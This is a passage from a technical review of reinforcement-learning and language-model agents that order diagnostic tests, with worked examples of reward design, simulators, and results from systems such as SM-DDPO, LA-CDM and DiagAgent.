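| Fine-tuned deep Q-network | 77.2% | 63.5 | 3.2 |

A random forest, which combines many decision trees, correctly diagnosed about 11 more of the roughly 113 test patients than the agent did. The agent used far fewer results and had a higher F1 score, averaged across diagnoses, which measures how well a method finds true cases without raising false alarms. But the average weights every diagnosis equally, and two diagnoses had only one test patient each. Diagnosing one of those patients correctly could raise the average by about ten points, which is more than the agent's lead.

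Much of what the agent learned from real records concerned sickle-cell anaemia. It found 9% of these cases after training on artificial patients alone, 65% after training on real records alone, and 83% after fine-tuning. The expert's tree found none, mostly because it called for a ferritin result that the patients' records lacked and then gave an inconclusive answer. The fine-tuned agent correctly diagnosed six of seven such patients. Some of this skill may be specific to the hospital, which is a reference centre for sickle-cell disease. The disease was the second most common class in the data, but in most other places small red cells more often point to iron deficiency.

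### Choosing laboratory panels at real prices

The anaemia agents treated all tests as equally expensive. Yu and colleagues instead used estimated US prices. Their three-part method, SM-DDPO (semi-model-based deep diagnosis policy optimisation), became a standard comparison for later work.

The imputer uses the results the agent has seen to fill in estimates of the rest. The researchers trained it in advance by hiding random entries in patients' rows and having it restore them. Such estimates can be biased when doctors chose which tests each patient received, as a later section explains. The classifier takes the completed row and outputs the probability of each outcome. The panel selector receives the completed row, the classifier's probabilities and the mask, then orders another panel or ends with a positive or negative diagnosis.

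Training alternates between the selector and the classifier. The selector works through a batch of patients and improves by PPO, which had failed on the artificial anaemia data. The classifier then trains on the incomplete rows this produces, the kind it will receive in use. An older method, which used a single Q-learning network both to choose tests and to learn rewards, did badly on the same data. Yu and colleagues suspect that the single network made training unstable when few patients had the condition.

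SM-DDPO was tested on predicting low ferritin from other blood tests in 43,472 hospital patients, acute kidney injury within 72 hours of admission in 23,950 intensive-care stays, and death in hospital among 5,783 patients with sepsis. None of these tasks is quite like diagnosing the man with chest pain, because the agent predicts either another laboratory value or a future event.

### Turning the F1 score into rewards

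Between 9% and 17% of patients in these data were positive cases, so a program that always answered "no" would be highly accurate. Yu and colleagues therefore aimed for a high F1 score, which balances recall (another name for sensitivity) against precision, the share of positive diagnoses that are right. Let TP, TN, FP and FN be the shares of all patients who are true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. Then:

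F1 = TP ÷ [TP + ½(FP + FN)] = 2TP ÷ (1 + TP − TN)

Reinforcement learning maximises an average of rewards, each of which depends on a single patient's episode. F1 cannot be split up like this because the value of one more correct diagnosis depends on how the policy does with everyone else. If 10 patients are ill and the policy gives 5 false alarms, finding a sixth ill patient raises F1 from 0.50 to 0.57, but finding the tenth raises it only from 0.75 to 0.80, so no fixed reward for a true positive can match both gains.

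Yu and colleagues get around this in three steps.

1. F1 rises whenever TP or TN rises. Take the policy with the highest F1 within a budget B, and let K be its share of true positives. No other policy within the budget can have at least K true positives and more true negatives, or its F1 would be higher. So the best policy also solves a simpler problem: maximise TN, subject to Cost ≤ B and TP ≥ K.

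2. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. TN, TP and Cost are all weighted sums of these frequencies, which makes the problem linear.

3. In a linear problem, prices can replace the limits. One price, λ ≥ 0, rewards true positives, and another, ρ ≤ 0, charges for tests. The objective becomes TN + λ(TP − K) + ρ(Cost − B). Since K and B are constants, the agent only has to maximise:

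TN + λ·TP + ρ·Cost

This is an ordinary sum of rewards. A true negative adds 1, a true positive adds λ, and each panel adds ρ times its price, which is a penalty because ρ is negative. The two-test example in the previous section has the same form, with λ = 10, because a missed disease was penalized ten times as heavily as a false alarm, and ρ = −0.1.

Nobody knows in advance which λ and ρ suit a given budget, so Yu and colleagues trained policies for 190 pairs of values and plotted each policy's F1 score against its cost. The upper edge of these points is the trade-off curve, or Pareto front, which shows the best score they found for each budget. In theory, every optimal policy is an exact solution for some λ and ρ, but trained networks only approximate those solutions. The researchers also picked the upper edge using scores on the test patients, so the curve probably favours policies that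 happened to score well on those patients.

F1 has its own drawback, since it counts a missed disease and a false alarm equally. In the two-test example, doing test A and then B only if A is positive has an F1 score of 0.90, slightly above the 0.89 for B alone, even though the first policy misses nearly three times as many patients with the disease.

### How much of the saving comes from adapting

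Yu and colleagues report savings of up to 85% on tests, with accuracy comparable to or better than that of models that use every panel. But a policy can also save money by ordering the same cheap panels for every patient rather than adapting to each one, and their results allow a comparison with that approach.

| Task | SM-DDPO | Two fixed panels | Best model with all panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low ferritin | 0.624 at $62 | 0.585 at $74 | 0.627 at $290 |
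| Kidney injury | 0.495 at $97 | 0.491 at $92 | 0.494 at $591 |
| Death from sepsis | 0.562 at $90 | 0.500 at $90 | 0.517 at $591 |

*F1 score and average cost per patient.*

For kidney injury and sepsis, the arterial blood gas panel accounts for $473 of the $591 total. A complete blood count and a comprehensive metabolic panel together cost $92, so ordering only these two for every patient already saves 84%.

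For kidney injury, choosing tests adaptively gained essentially nothing. An ordinary tree-based classifier using the fixed pair in the table scored 0.491 for $5 less. In the appendix's averages, the fixed pair scored slightly higher, at 0.491 against 0.489. The adaptive policy may not have adapted much, since Yu and colleagues report that it recommended creatinine, which is part of the metabolic panel, for 95% of patients.

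The sepsis result looks better, but it comes from only 579 held-out patients, about 84 of whom died. The reported precision and recall imply that the policy flagged about 87 patients, about 48 of them correctly. If five fewer of those flags had been correct, its F1 score would have been 0.50, the same as for the fixed panels. In the appendix, the average F1 scores are closer, at 0.532 for the policy and 0.489 for the fixed panels, each with a standard deviation of almost 0.04. The tree-based classifier with two fixed panels also had a higher AUROC than SM-DDPO (0.864 against 0.845), so it was better at ranking patients by risk.

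Ferritin is the best case for adaptation, which scores higher and costs less there than the fixed pair, though the average gap in the appendix is a modest 0.025. The 79% saving against the full set of tests also looks too large. The listed prices of the six panels add up to $260, not $290, and two of the panels only repeat tests from larger ones. All 39 results should therefore cost $198, which would make the saving 69%.

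Adapting to the patient brought a small gain in one task, an uncertain gain in another and none in the third. Most of the saving in the two intensive-care tasks came from dropping one expensive panel, which a hospital could do with a written rule. Adaptation could still be useful elsewhere, since there was little to adapt with only four panels, two of them cheap and informative. A study that compares an adaptive policy only with ordering every test cannot show how much the adaptation contributed.

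Newer methods have cut costs further. On Alzheimer's disease data, *SCOPE-AD* had the highest F1 score of the methods compared, at an average cost of $50.46 per patient, 63.6% less than SM-DDPO.

### Learning from records across 76 hospitals

The largest of these studies is *AI-Driven Diagnostic Assistance in Medical Inquiry* (2024), from Shenzhen, China. Its data came from 76 hospitals and included 339,020 emergency and 561,659 paediatric consultations. Most were for children with respiratory infections, even in the emergency departments, where the median age was 5.2 years. A language-processing program turned each record into a list of findings. The agent, MedRIA, asks about symptoms and history, then requests physical examinations, then tests, and finally gives a diagnosis. It cannot return to an earlier stage.

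MedRIA's reward partly trains it to imitate the doctor. It earns a bonus for each question that the doctor also asked, and it loses points if it moves on before covering what the doctor covered. It earns the largest single reward for matching the doctor's diagnosis. Another term rewards questions that change the predicted diagnosis. This term uses the absolute size of the change, so an answer that moves the prediction away from the doctor's diagnosis can earn as much as one that moves it closer.

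MedRIA is not penalized for asking questions, and on its own it asked slightly more than the doctors had in emergency care (14.2 against 13.3). Its accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 74.4% for a classifier that received everything the doctors had recorded and tried to reproduce their diagnoses. MedRIA was at a disadvantage in this comparison because about 42% of its questions had no answer in the records.

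The study's abstract reports that MedRIA cut doctors' questions to 46% of the original number in emergency care and 43% in paediatrics. These figures come from a simulation in which the doctor asked MedRIA's suggested question if the patient's record contained an answer, and otherwise asked a random question from the record. The 46% counts only the questions that the doctor had to come up with. The total number of questions per emergency patient fell only slightly, from 13.3 to 12.6, and accuracy stayed about the same. MedRIA could still help a junior doctor who is unsure what to ask, but these results do not show that it would shorten consultations.

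The external test used 950 online consultations about four childhood illnesses and checked only the order of the questions. MedRIA and the doctors disagreed on the order of 32% of pairs of questions, whereas random ordering would give about 50%. The fixed stages probably account for some of that agreement. MedRIA also requested only 28% of the tests that the online doctors had recommended. The researchers had already noticed that it relied on tests much less than doctors did. They suggest that doctors order some tests to judge a disease's severity and choose a treatment. A reward based on the diagnosis doesn't give the agent credit for ordering tests for those purposes.

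### Is reinforcement learning better than a greedy rule?

The main alternative to reinforcement learning is a greedy rule, which does not plan ahead, like the one-step rule in the previous section. The usual version picks the test a with the largest value of:

I(y; x_a | x_S) ÷ c_a

The numerator, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the result x_a should reduce uncertainty about the diagnosis y, given the results x_S so far. The denominator is the test's cost. The earlier rule used the value of information instead.

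*Learning-To-Measure* (2025) cites a guarantee that greedy selection, given a fixed number of tests, achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best policy's expected reward. The main condition is that a test never becomes more useful after other results arrive. This condition fails when results are informative only together, as a chest X-ray and an ECG may be in the paper's example.

*AFABench* tested whether planning ahead makes up for this weakness in practice. It compared greedy methods, several kinds of reinforcement learning, fixed sets of features and AACO, which plans ahead without reinforcement learning. The tasks included diagnosing diabetes and predicting death in intensive care. Greedy methods were often among the best. AACO did clearly better on a few data sets, including one from a clinical trial, but the reinforcement-learning methods generally did not match it, and many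 of them gave very different results between runs. When every patient had the same budget, a fixed set of features was among the best methods for predicting both diabetes and intensive-care deaths, which fits the results for SM-DDPO.

The benchmark also includes an artificial problem designed to defeat greedy selection. One feature identifies which block of other features is informative but gives no information about the answer itself, much as a doctor's first question might show which group of tests to order without making any diagnosis more likely. A greedy rule therefore assigns it no value. With five blocks and no noise, greedy selection needs 8.9 features on average to be certain of the answer, while the best policy needs 3.25. The researchers plotted the choices of two reinforcement-learning methods. One learned to use the key feature consistently, though it did not always request it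 first, and the other never used it.

The benchmark mostly used the same price for every feature, which may hide the benefit, seen in the two-test example, of starting with a cheap test. Greedy methods have another weakness when they learn from incomplete records. The usual estimate of information gain undervalues tests that doctors rarely ordered, as Kobayashi, Madaan and Joshi (2026) show in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Policies with Tabular Foundation Models*.

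*Information Templates* (Huang, Dinh and Oliva, 2025) describes a method in between. It first learns a small library of feature sets that are informative together, then uses the library to guide each choice. This lets the agent recognise a useful combination without searching every possible sequence. The researchers report better results at lower cost than earlier methods.

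## How are language-model agents trained to order tests?

The agents in the previous section could not read text, such as a radiologist's report on a CT scan. In *Language Agents for Hypothesis-Driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) tested one of these agents, SM-DDPO, on emergency patients who each had one of four abdominal diseases. Using only laboratory values, SM-DDPO averaged 37.0% accuracy across the diseases, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models can read imaging reports and patients' own accounts, and several groups have now used reinforcement learning to train them to order tests.

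### When the state is a conversation

For a language-model agent, the state is the conversation so far, which consists of the patient's history, the agent's earlier messages and the results it has received. The action is the agent's next message, such as a request for a CT scan. The model writes each message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a single work-up can involve thousands of choices. Most of the reward comes at the end.

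An agent that writes free text may ask for a "CBC" when the record lists a "complete blood count", so the environment has to match the names before it can return a result. Diagnoses need matching too, and developers usually have a second language model judge whether the agent's diagnosis means the same as the recorded one. When Gao and colleagues tested their judge, it accepted 91% of true synonyms and rejected 94% of different diseases. Errors like these make some training rewards wrong even when the recorded diagnosis is right.

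A language model has already been trained on a lot of medical text, so its first choices are far from random. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns the format and some sensible habits by reproducing example work-ups. It then tries work-ups of its own during reinforcement learning.

### One GRPO update

Most of these agents learn by group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The model attempts the same case several times, and the algorithm reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. Each attempt gets an advantage:

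advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose the man with chest pain has a narrowed coronary artery, and the reference work-up is an ECG, a troponin test and a coronary CT scan. The model attempts the case five times. The rewards below follow the scoring rule of DiagAgent, described later in this section. An attempt earns 1 for the right diagnosis, 0.5 times the F1 score of its test list against the reference list, and 0.1 for finishing within 12 turns.

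| Attempt | Tests ordered | Diagnosis | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ECG, troponin, CT | Right | 1.60 | +1.00 |
| 2 | ECG, troponin, CT and two others | Right | 1.48 | +0.79 |
| 3 | CT | Right | 1.35 | +0.58 |
| 4 | ECG, troponin | Wrong | 0.50 | −0.85 |
| 5 | None | Wrong | 0.10 | −1.52 |

The algorithm then raises the probability of every token the model wrote in attempts 1 to 3 and lowers it for every token in attempts 4 and 5, in proportion to the advantages. To keep the steps small, it stops pushing a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set amount, often 20%. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting too far from where it started. PPO, the older method that SM-DDPO uses, normally trains a second network to predict the expected reward, whereas GRPO uses the group's average reward.

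The model learns only from differences in reward within the group. All five attempts earned the 0.1 for finishing on time, so it had no effect. If all five had earned the same total, the model would have learned nothing from the case. The two needless tests in attempt 2 lowered its total by only 0.125, so this reward weakly discourages over-testing.

The example also shows a weakness of GRPO. In attempt 4, ordering an ECG and a troponin test was sensible, and the mistake was stopping there. GRPO nevertheless makes all of that attempt's choices less likely. Attempts 1 and 2 make the same two orders more likely, which partly cancels the error here. In general, the model needs many attempts to separate good steps from bad ones.

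### Two agents for abdominal pain

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained their system, LA-CDM, on MIMIC-CDM, a set of records from 2,400 patients at a Boston hospital. Each patient had appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the colon) or pancreatitis. The system starts with a summary of the patient's history and can then request a physical examination, four kinds of imaging and seven laboratory panels.

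LA-CDM splits the work between two agents that share one 7-billion-parameter language model. The hypothesis agent names the most likely of the four diseases and states its confidence from 0 to 10. The decision agent reads both outputs and the test results so far, writes brief reasoning, and then either orders a test or gives a diagnosis. Because the agents share weights, training one also changes the other.

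Training alternates between three objectives, with 100 steps on each. The hypothesis agent learns to name the recorded disease by supervised fine-tuning, using whatever results were available at that point in the work-up. It also learns to state its confidence through GRPO, with this reward for a confidence c between 0 and 1:

log(c) if the hypothesis is right, and log(1 − c) if it is wrong

If the hypothesis has a probability p of being right and the agent states a confidence c, the expected reward is p × log(c) + (1 − p) × log(1 − c). This is highest when c equals p, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward. For example, when p is 0.7, the expected reward is −0.61 for a stated confidence of 0.7, −0.93 for 0.95 and −0.69 for 0.5. Training reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy from 0.069 to 0.037.

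The decision agent also trains with GRPO. It gains a fixed reward for a correct diagnosis and loses points for a wrong one and for each test it orders. The deduction for a test is proportional to the hospital's list price, which is $50 for a urinalysis, $1,306 for a CT scan and $4,866 for an MRI. Bani-Harouni and colleagues scaled the deductions so that those for all the tests add up to the reward for a correct diagnosis. The deduction for a CT scan is 13% of that reward. Leaving aside the penalty for a wrong diagnosis, the agent should therefore order a CT scan whenever it would raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 13 percentage points. The penalty lowers this threshold.

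### Results on the four diseases

| Method | Mean accuracy over four diseases | Test cost per patient |
|---|---|---|
| LA-CDM before training | 64.5% | $1,522 |
| Prompting alone (ReAct) | 74.9% | $1,480 |
| LA-CDM after training | 81.3% | $1,296 |
| Model given every recorded result | 92.8% | $3,793 |

ReAct, a standard prompting method, is the best baseline for measuring what training added, because the two-agent design did worse than ReAct before training. The trained system was 6.4 points more accurate than ReAct and cost $185 less per patient. Most of the saving came from the price penalty. Without it, the trained system reached 82.3% accuracy at a cost of $1,428.

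The test set had only about 240 patients, so the figures for single diseases are unstable. When the researchers retrained the system with prices that differed by at most 7%, its accuracy fell from 83.6% to 75.0% on cholecystitis and rose from 75.0% to 83.6% on diverticulitis. Mean accuracy changed by only one point. Removing the hypothesis agent lowered mean accuracy by 3.8 points, which suggests that the agent helps, though more training runs would make this clearer.

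The tests also varied with the suspected disease. The system ordered an ultrasound in 64.9% of suspected cholecystitis cases and a CT scan in 85.1% of suspected appendicitis cases, in line with clinical guidelines. Although its confidence was well calibrated on average, the system committed prematurely in one failed case. The hypothesis agent quickly became very confident in the wrong disease, and the decision agent gave a diagnosis without stating a reason.

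The records do not contain every test for every patient. When the agent requests a missing one, the environment returns a message that the test is unavailable and prompts the agent for a different action. The agent can therefore learn to skip tests that doctors ordered, but not the value of tests they overlooked, so it cannot learn to correct the late and missing orders behind most of the diagnostic errors in the Swiss hospital study. The message that a test is unavailable can also hint at what the doctor suspected, which creates a bias that a later section examines. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest simulating the missing results.

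### A language model that generates test results

*Evolving Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a simulator, DiagGym, a language model that writes a result for any test an agent requests. Its training data were 114,239 patient records from MIMIC-IV, the larger database from which MIMIC-CDM was drawn. The records cover 4,897 diseases and average 29 examinations each.

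DiagGym learned to predict the text of each recorded test result from the patient's history, the final diagnosis, the earlier results and the name of the test. When an agent trains inside DiagGym, the agent picks the next test and DiagGym generates the result. Giving DiagGym the diagnosis, which the agent does not receive, keeps the results consistent with one disease.

Qiu and colleagues tested the simulator on 863 patients who were not in its training data, each with a different disease. Three physicians reviewed 100 of these cases and rated the similarity between generated and real results at 4.49 out of 5 on average. At least two of the three judged the full sequence of results coherent in 95% of cases. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger general-purpose model working from a prompt alone, scored 4.09 for similarity and 54% for coherence. The physicians said it often inferred too much from the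 diagnosis and produced overly severe findings.

An automated rater, OpenAI's GPT-4o, marked 89% of DeepSeek-V3's sequences as coherent, so it apparently missed many faults that the physicians noticed. This is a reason to trust the physicians' ratings of DiagGym more than the automated ones.

The generated numbers varied less than real ones (normalised variance 3.46 against 5.31), so an agent gets less practice with unusual values. Individual results can also be inaccurate. For a woman with a blocked bile duct, DiagGym gave a bilirubin level of 6.7 mg/dL, while the record had 4.3. A doctor would interpret both in the same way because they are far above the normal limit of 1.5, but an error of that size near a cut-off could change the diagnosis.

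All these comparisons used tests that doctors had ordered. DiagGym is meant to supply results for tests they did not order, and the records contain no real results to compare those with.

### How DiagAgent performed

Qiu and colleagues trained three versions of DiagAgent, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They used supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 cases, then trained each version in DiagGym using GRPO, with five attempts per case and the reward from the worked example. A language model selected the reference tests by picking the most informative ones from each patient's record, so the reward partly favours imitating past doctors.

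The researchers evaluated the agents on 750 cases that a physician had checked. In the first evaluation, each agent received real results from part of the work-up and had to suggest the next test or give a diagnosis. The 14-billion-parameter version of DiagAgent diagnosed 87.9% of cases correctly, compared with 78.9% for the best of the other models. The patient's record included 68.5% of the tests it suggested, compared with 31.6% for the best of the others. The gap in suggested tests is less informative because it measures agreement with past orders, which only DiagAgent was trained to match.

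In the second evaluation, the agents ran whole work-ups inside DiagGym. The same version of DiagAgent was right in 61.3% of cases after an average of 6.7 turns. DeepSeek-V3, the most accurate of the others, was right in 47.1% after an average of 2.5 turns. Much of DiagAgent's lead may come from gathering more evidence before making a diagnosis. The comparison models all date from 2024 and 2025, so the results do not show how DiagAgent would compare with current models.

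Supervised fine-tuning on the full training set reached only 46.0%, about 15 points below reinforcement learning. Rewarding the diagnosis alone gave 58.4%, so the reward for ordering reference tests added about three points. But the reinforcement-learning agent was trained in DiagGym, the same simulator used to test it, and the supervised agent was not, so some of the 15-point gap may reflect familiarity with the simulator. The 87.9% on real results is better evidence that the agent's diagnostic skill carries over to patients, although doctors had chosen the tests in that evaluation.

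Qiu and colleagues also scored how each agent reached its diagnosis. Two physicians independently wrote criteria covering steps such as ordering appropriate tests and narrowing the possible diagnoses. A third reviewed the criteria, and a fourth weighted each one from 0 to 10. The final set had 973 criteria for 99 cases. GPT-4o then judged which criteria each agent had met. DiagAgent earned 32.9% of the available points, seven or eight percentage points more than the next-best model.

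The low score is partly due to criteria about treatment, which DiagAgent was never trained for. In one case, an unstable patient had a ruptured ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb). DiagAgent ordered a pregnancy test and an ultrasound and made the right diagnosis, but it did not call for resuscitation or alert the surgeons, the steps with the highest weights. Qiu and colleagues regard emergency care as outside the agent's task. But a safe test-ordering policy has to recognise when a patient like this cannot wait for the next result before being treated.

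### Training on published case reports

Several teams use published case reports instead of hospital records. *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) turned 2,896 reports into interactive cases. Its main model, with 8 billion parameters, learned by supervised fine-tuning on work-ups that two stronger models carried out in these cases. Its accuracy on MedR-Bench, a benchmark of clinical cases, rose from 51% to 74%. Fine-tuning on ideal work-ups, in which every test was available and informative, did not help. The model trained this way learned the format but got stuck when a case departed from the ideal.

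Hsu and colleagues later extended this work by training a 27-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Its accuracy on MedR-Bench rose from 46% to 55% after fine-tuning and to 77% after reinforcement learning. The reward gives credit for a test in the case report only if the agent's leading diagnosis afterwards is no further from the correct one than before, as measured on a graph of related diseases. With a reward based only on overlap with the reported tests, accuracy was similar (75%), but the leading diagnosis got worse after 15.2% of tests, compared with 4.6% under this reward.

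If the agent orders a test that is missing from the case report, MedAction's environment marks it as unavailable. In the main version, the prompt instructs the agent to treat this as a reason to consider a different diagnosis. This advice may work on case reports, because they tend to include the tests that led to the diagnosis. But in a hospital, a test may be unavailable because a scanner is broken, which is no evidence about the patient's disease.

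*TrustMed-RL* trains an 8-billion-parameter model that reads images as well as text, using reports of rare diseases. Its reward depends on how much imaging evidence the agent obtained:

reward = d × (0.10 + 0.90 × √c)

Here d is the credit for the diagnosis, and c is the share of the case's imaging records for which the agent obtained a specialist's report. A fully correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.74 with half of them and 1 with all of them. LA-CDM's reward is close to the opposite, since it gives zero to an agent that orders every test and diagnoses correctly. The formula discourages lucky guesses, but it also rewards the agent for requesting scans that a patient may not need.

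*TrustMed-RL* addresses the weakness of GRPO described above by using a variant called GiGPO, which compares individual decisions made at similar stages of the same case as well as whole attempts. Accuracy on 2,500 cases was 37.1% with GiGPO, 34.5% with GRPO and 24.7% with supervised fine-tuning alone. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 54.2%. The GiGPO agent obtained 73.2% of the available test findings, up from 57.1% after supervised fine-tuning.

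Two senior physicians reviewed 200 of the agent's work-ups and gave 83% of them at least 4 out of 5 for being grounded in the evidence. The automated scoring had already accepted all 200 as correct, so the ratings do not cover the agent's failures. During reinforcement learning, the agent got worse at catching images that showed the wrong part of the body. The fine-tuned model caught 73.3% of them, and the GiGPO agent caught 52.6%.

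### Unreliable answers and divided roles

MedExAgent, which Gao and colleagues trained with unreliable information, also questions a patient played by a second language model. The simulated patient may name the wrong body part, confuse one sensation with another, play down or omit a symptom, misstate how long a symptom has lasted, suggest a mistaken self-diagnosis or answer vaguely. Examination reports may name the wrong body part, omit a finding or use ambiguous wording. None of the examination errors changes a number, such as a troponin value, so the agent gets no practice with wrong laboratory results.

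Training with these errors raised accuracy from 25.4% to 31.4% on patients from case reports. On AgentClinic-MedQA, a set of 201 cases from outside the training data, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 37.8%, but each figure has a margin of error of almost 7 points. Because the test patients gave no deliberately misleading answers, the results suggest that the errors made training more effective in general, but do not show that the agent can cope with a confused patient.

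MedExAgent's reward penalizes the cost and discomfort of unnecessary examinations. When Gao and colleagues removed this penalty, the average number of examinations on AgentClinic-MedQA rose from 3.1 to 7.7 and accuracy fell to 26.4%.

*Salus* divides the work between three roles. One considers possible diseases, another decides whether more evidence is needed, and the third proposes tests. The roles train together on feedback that favours decisions based on evidence over quick guesses. According to *Salus-7B*, ShuohaoGao-THU's public description of the model, training starts from a 7-billion-parameter model and applies supervised fine-tuning, then GRPO. Salus was more accurate than much larger systems on CompDiag-Bench, its own benchmark of complex cases.

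| System | Data source | Simulator | Reward | Test set | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LA-CDM | Hospital records | Returns recorded results, refuses others | Diagnosis minus test prices, plus calibrated confidence | About 240 patients, four diseases | 81.3% |
| DiagAgent | Hospital records | Generates every result | Diagnosis, overlap with reference tests, finishing on time | 750 cases inside DiagGym | 61.3% |
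| MedAction (GRPO version) | Case reports | Returns reported results, refuses others | Diagnosis, plus reported tests that do not worsen the leading diagnosis | MedR-Bench; 300 rare-disease cases | 77%; 73% |
| MedExAgent | Synthetic patients and case reports | Language model plays the patient; unrecorded tests are normal | Diagnosis and matching tests, minus cost and discomfort | 201 AgentClinic-MedQA cases | 37.8% |
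| *Salus* | Complex cases | Interactive cases in CompDiag-Bench | Careful, evidence-based decisions | CompDiag-Bench | Above much larger models |
| *TrustMed-RL* | Rare-disease case reports | Returns reported findings and images | Diagnosis, scaled by imaging reports obtained | 2,500 cases | 37.1% |

These accuracies can't be used to rank the systems because their tasks differ. LA-CDM chooses among four diseases, whereas the *TrustMed-RL* agent has to name a rare disease without a list of options. The systems also have different rules about which tests are available and what happens when a result is missing.

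### What can a generated result teach?

Like DiagGym, some other environments make up results. The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, presented in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), generates plausible findings for tests that its 304 published cases do not describe. MedExAgent's environment uses a cruder method. It returns "No significant findings" for any available examination that is missing from the patient's record, so an agent that orders a useful test the doctor overlooked will get a normal result, even if the real one would have been abnormal.

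To learn a good policy, an agent needs test results that occur with the right probabilities, given the patient's condition and the earlier findings. These are the transition probabilities of the Markov decision process. The results need not match those that each patient would really have had, so an agent could learn as well from simulated patients as from real ones if the simulator had these probabilities exactly right. Errors in the probabilities lead the agent to learn a policy that suits the simulator but may not suit real patients.

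In the two-test example, suppose a simulator makes test A too informative, so that it is positive in 99% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it, instead of 90% and 20%. In this simulator, no result from test B can change the best diagnosis once the result of A is known, so the agent learns to order A alone. Its expected total cost is 1.55 in the simulator but would be 3.80 with real patients, for whom the best policy has an expected total cost of 3.30. Among 1,000 real patients, the agent would raise 180 false alarms, compared with about 4 under the best policy. Further testing in the same simulator would not reveal the problem, because the simulated results would be wrong in the same way.

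DiagGym could make tests too informative in this way because it receives the final diagnosis before it generates each result. The physicians found that it largely avoided unjustified abnormal findings, but they did not measure how often each test gave a falsely normal or falsely abnormal result. The training records also contain only tests that doctors had a reason to order, so DiagGym may generate abnormal scans too often for patients whose doctors saw no need for a scan. The history and diagnosis it receives may correct part of this.

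DiagGym's training data and MIMIC-CDM also omit how a patient's test results change over time, because both keep only the first result when a patient had the same test more than once. An agent therefore can't learn from either one to repeat the troponin test for the man with chest pain.

Even a simulator with perfect probabilities could not show what would have happened to a particular patient. If the man never had a CT scan, a generated report describes what the scan might show in someone like him, but his own arteries may look different. DiagAgent's 61.3% is therefore its accuracy on simulated versions of the 750 patients, not the share of the real patients it would have diagnosed correctly in the hospital.

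Researchers can reduce the risk of an agent fitting one simulator's errors by testing it in a different one. Gao and colleagues did this for conversation, using one language model to play the patient during reinforcement learning and another during evaluation. A stronger check on generated test results would use patients who all received the same full set of tests, whatever their doctors suspected. Researchers could then hide some of the results, generate replacements, and compare how often the real and generated results were positive in people with and without each disease.

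## What does an agent learn when its reward leaves something out?

Even in a perfect simulator, an agent can learn a harmful policy if its reward misstates what matters to patients, and the reward then has to be corrected. Training can also fail when the reward is sound, because the agent may settle on a shortcut that scores fairly well and never find the best policy. Fixing this requires changing how the agent learns.

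### When the best policy is to order nothing

In the two-test example, a missed disease cost 100, a false alarm cost 10, and the best policy was to order test A and then B only if A was positive. Suppose the developer lowers the cost of a missed disease to 20 and changes nothing else. Calling everyone healthy now has an expected cost of 0.1 × 20, or 2.00. The old policy has this expected cost:

1.81 (tests) + 0.036 (false alarms) + 0.0145 × 20 (missed disease) = 2.14

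The best policy is now to order no tests and call everyone healthy. It is 90% accurate and misses every patient who has the disease.

To find where the switch occurs, let M be the cost of a missed disease. Calling everyone healthy costs 0.1M, and the testing policy costs 1.846 + 0.0145M. The two are equal when M = 1.846 ÷ 0.0855, or about 21.6. This is also the testing policy's cost, in tests and false alarms, per sick patient found. If M is lower, the agent should call everyone healthy without testing. The same calculation gives further switches at higher values of M.

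| Cost of a missed disease | Best policy | Missed, per 1,000 patients | False alarms, per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 21.6 | Call everyone healthy without testing | 100 | 0 |
| 21.6 to 140 | A, then B only if A is positive | 14.5 | 3.6 |
| 140 to 434 | B alone | 5 | 18 |
| 434 to about 7,700 | A, diagnose if positive, order B if negative | 0.5 | 194 |

The policy changes in jumps. Raising the penalty from 21 to 22 cuts the number of missed patients from 100 to 14.5, but raising it from 30 to 130 has no effect.

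A reward for accuracy belongs in the first row because it penalizes a missed disease and a false alarm equally. Rewards of this kind are still common. The objective in *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) is 1 divided by the rank of the correct diagnosis in the agent's final list, minus a penalty for the cost of the tests. An agent that ranks the correct diagnosis second earns 0.5 before test costs, whether it has put a strained muscle above a heart attack or a heart attack above a strained muscle.

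Trained systems sometimes stop testing altogether. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, analysed a greedy rule that scores each test by its expected information gain minus λ times its price, and stops when no score is above zero. If nearly all patients have the same outcome, there is little uncertainty to remove, so every test can score below zero from the start. A budget does not prevent this, because it limits spending but does not require any.

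A milder version appeared in Bingham's experiment on predicting deaths among 12,000 intensive-care patients. With a penalty on cost, the rule stopped after spending an average of $22 of a possible $74 and had an F1 score of 0.625. Buying every panel raised the score to 0.671. Whether the better predictions are worth another $52 per patient depends on how much harm a wrong prediction does, which the rule does not take into account.

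### Shortcuts under a sound reward

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz built three simulated tasks for which they could calculate the best policy exactly. In the diagnostic task, the agent starts with a patient's chest or abdominal complaint, can ask about 18 findings, and chooses among five actions, from routine evaluation to emergency treatment. In the refill task, it decides whether a patient should continue a drug. In the dosing task, it chooses one of three intensities of blood-thinning treatment, weighing the risk of a clot against the risk of bleeding.

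All three tasks use the same form of reward:

R = U(μ, a) − 0.03 × n

Here μ is the patient's hidden condition, a is the action the agent commits to, and n is the number of questions it asked. U is a table of utilities that the researchers set by hand. In one emergency case with chest pain, an agent following the best policy asks about troponin, the ECG, breathlessness and blood pressure, finds all four abnormal, and starts emergency treatment. The utility is 0.95, so the reward is 0.95 − 4 × 0.03 = 0.83.

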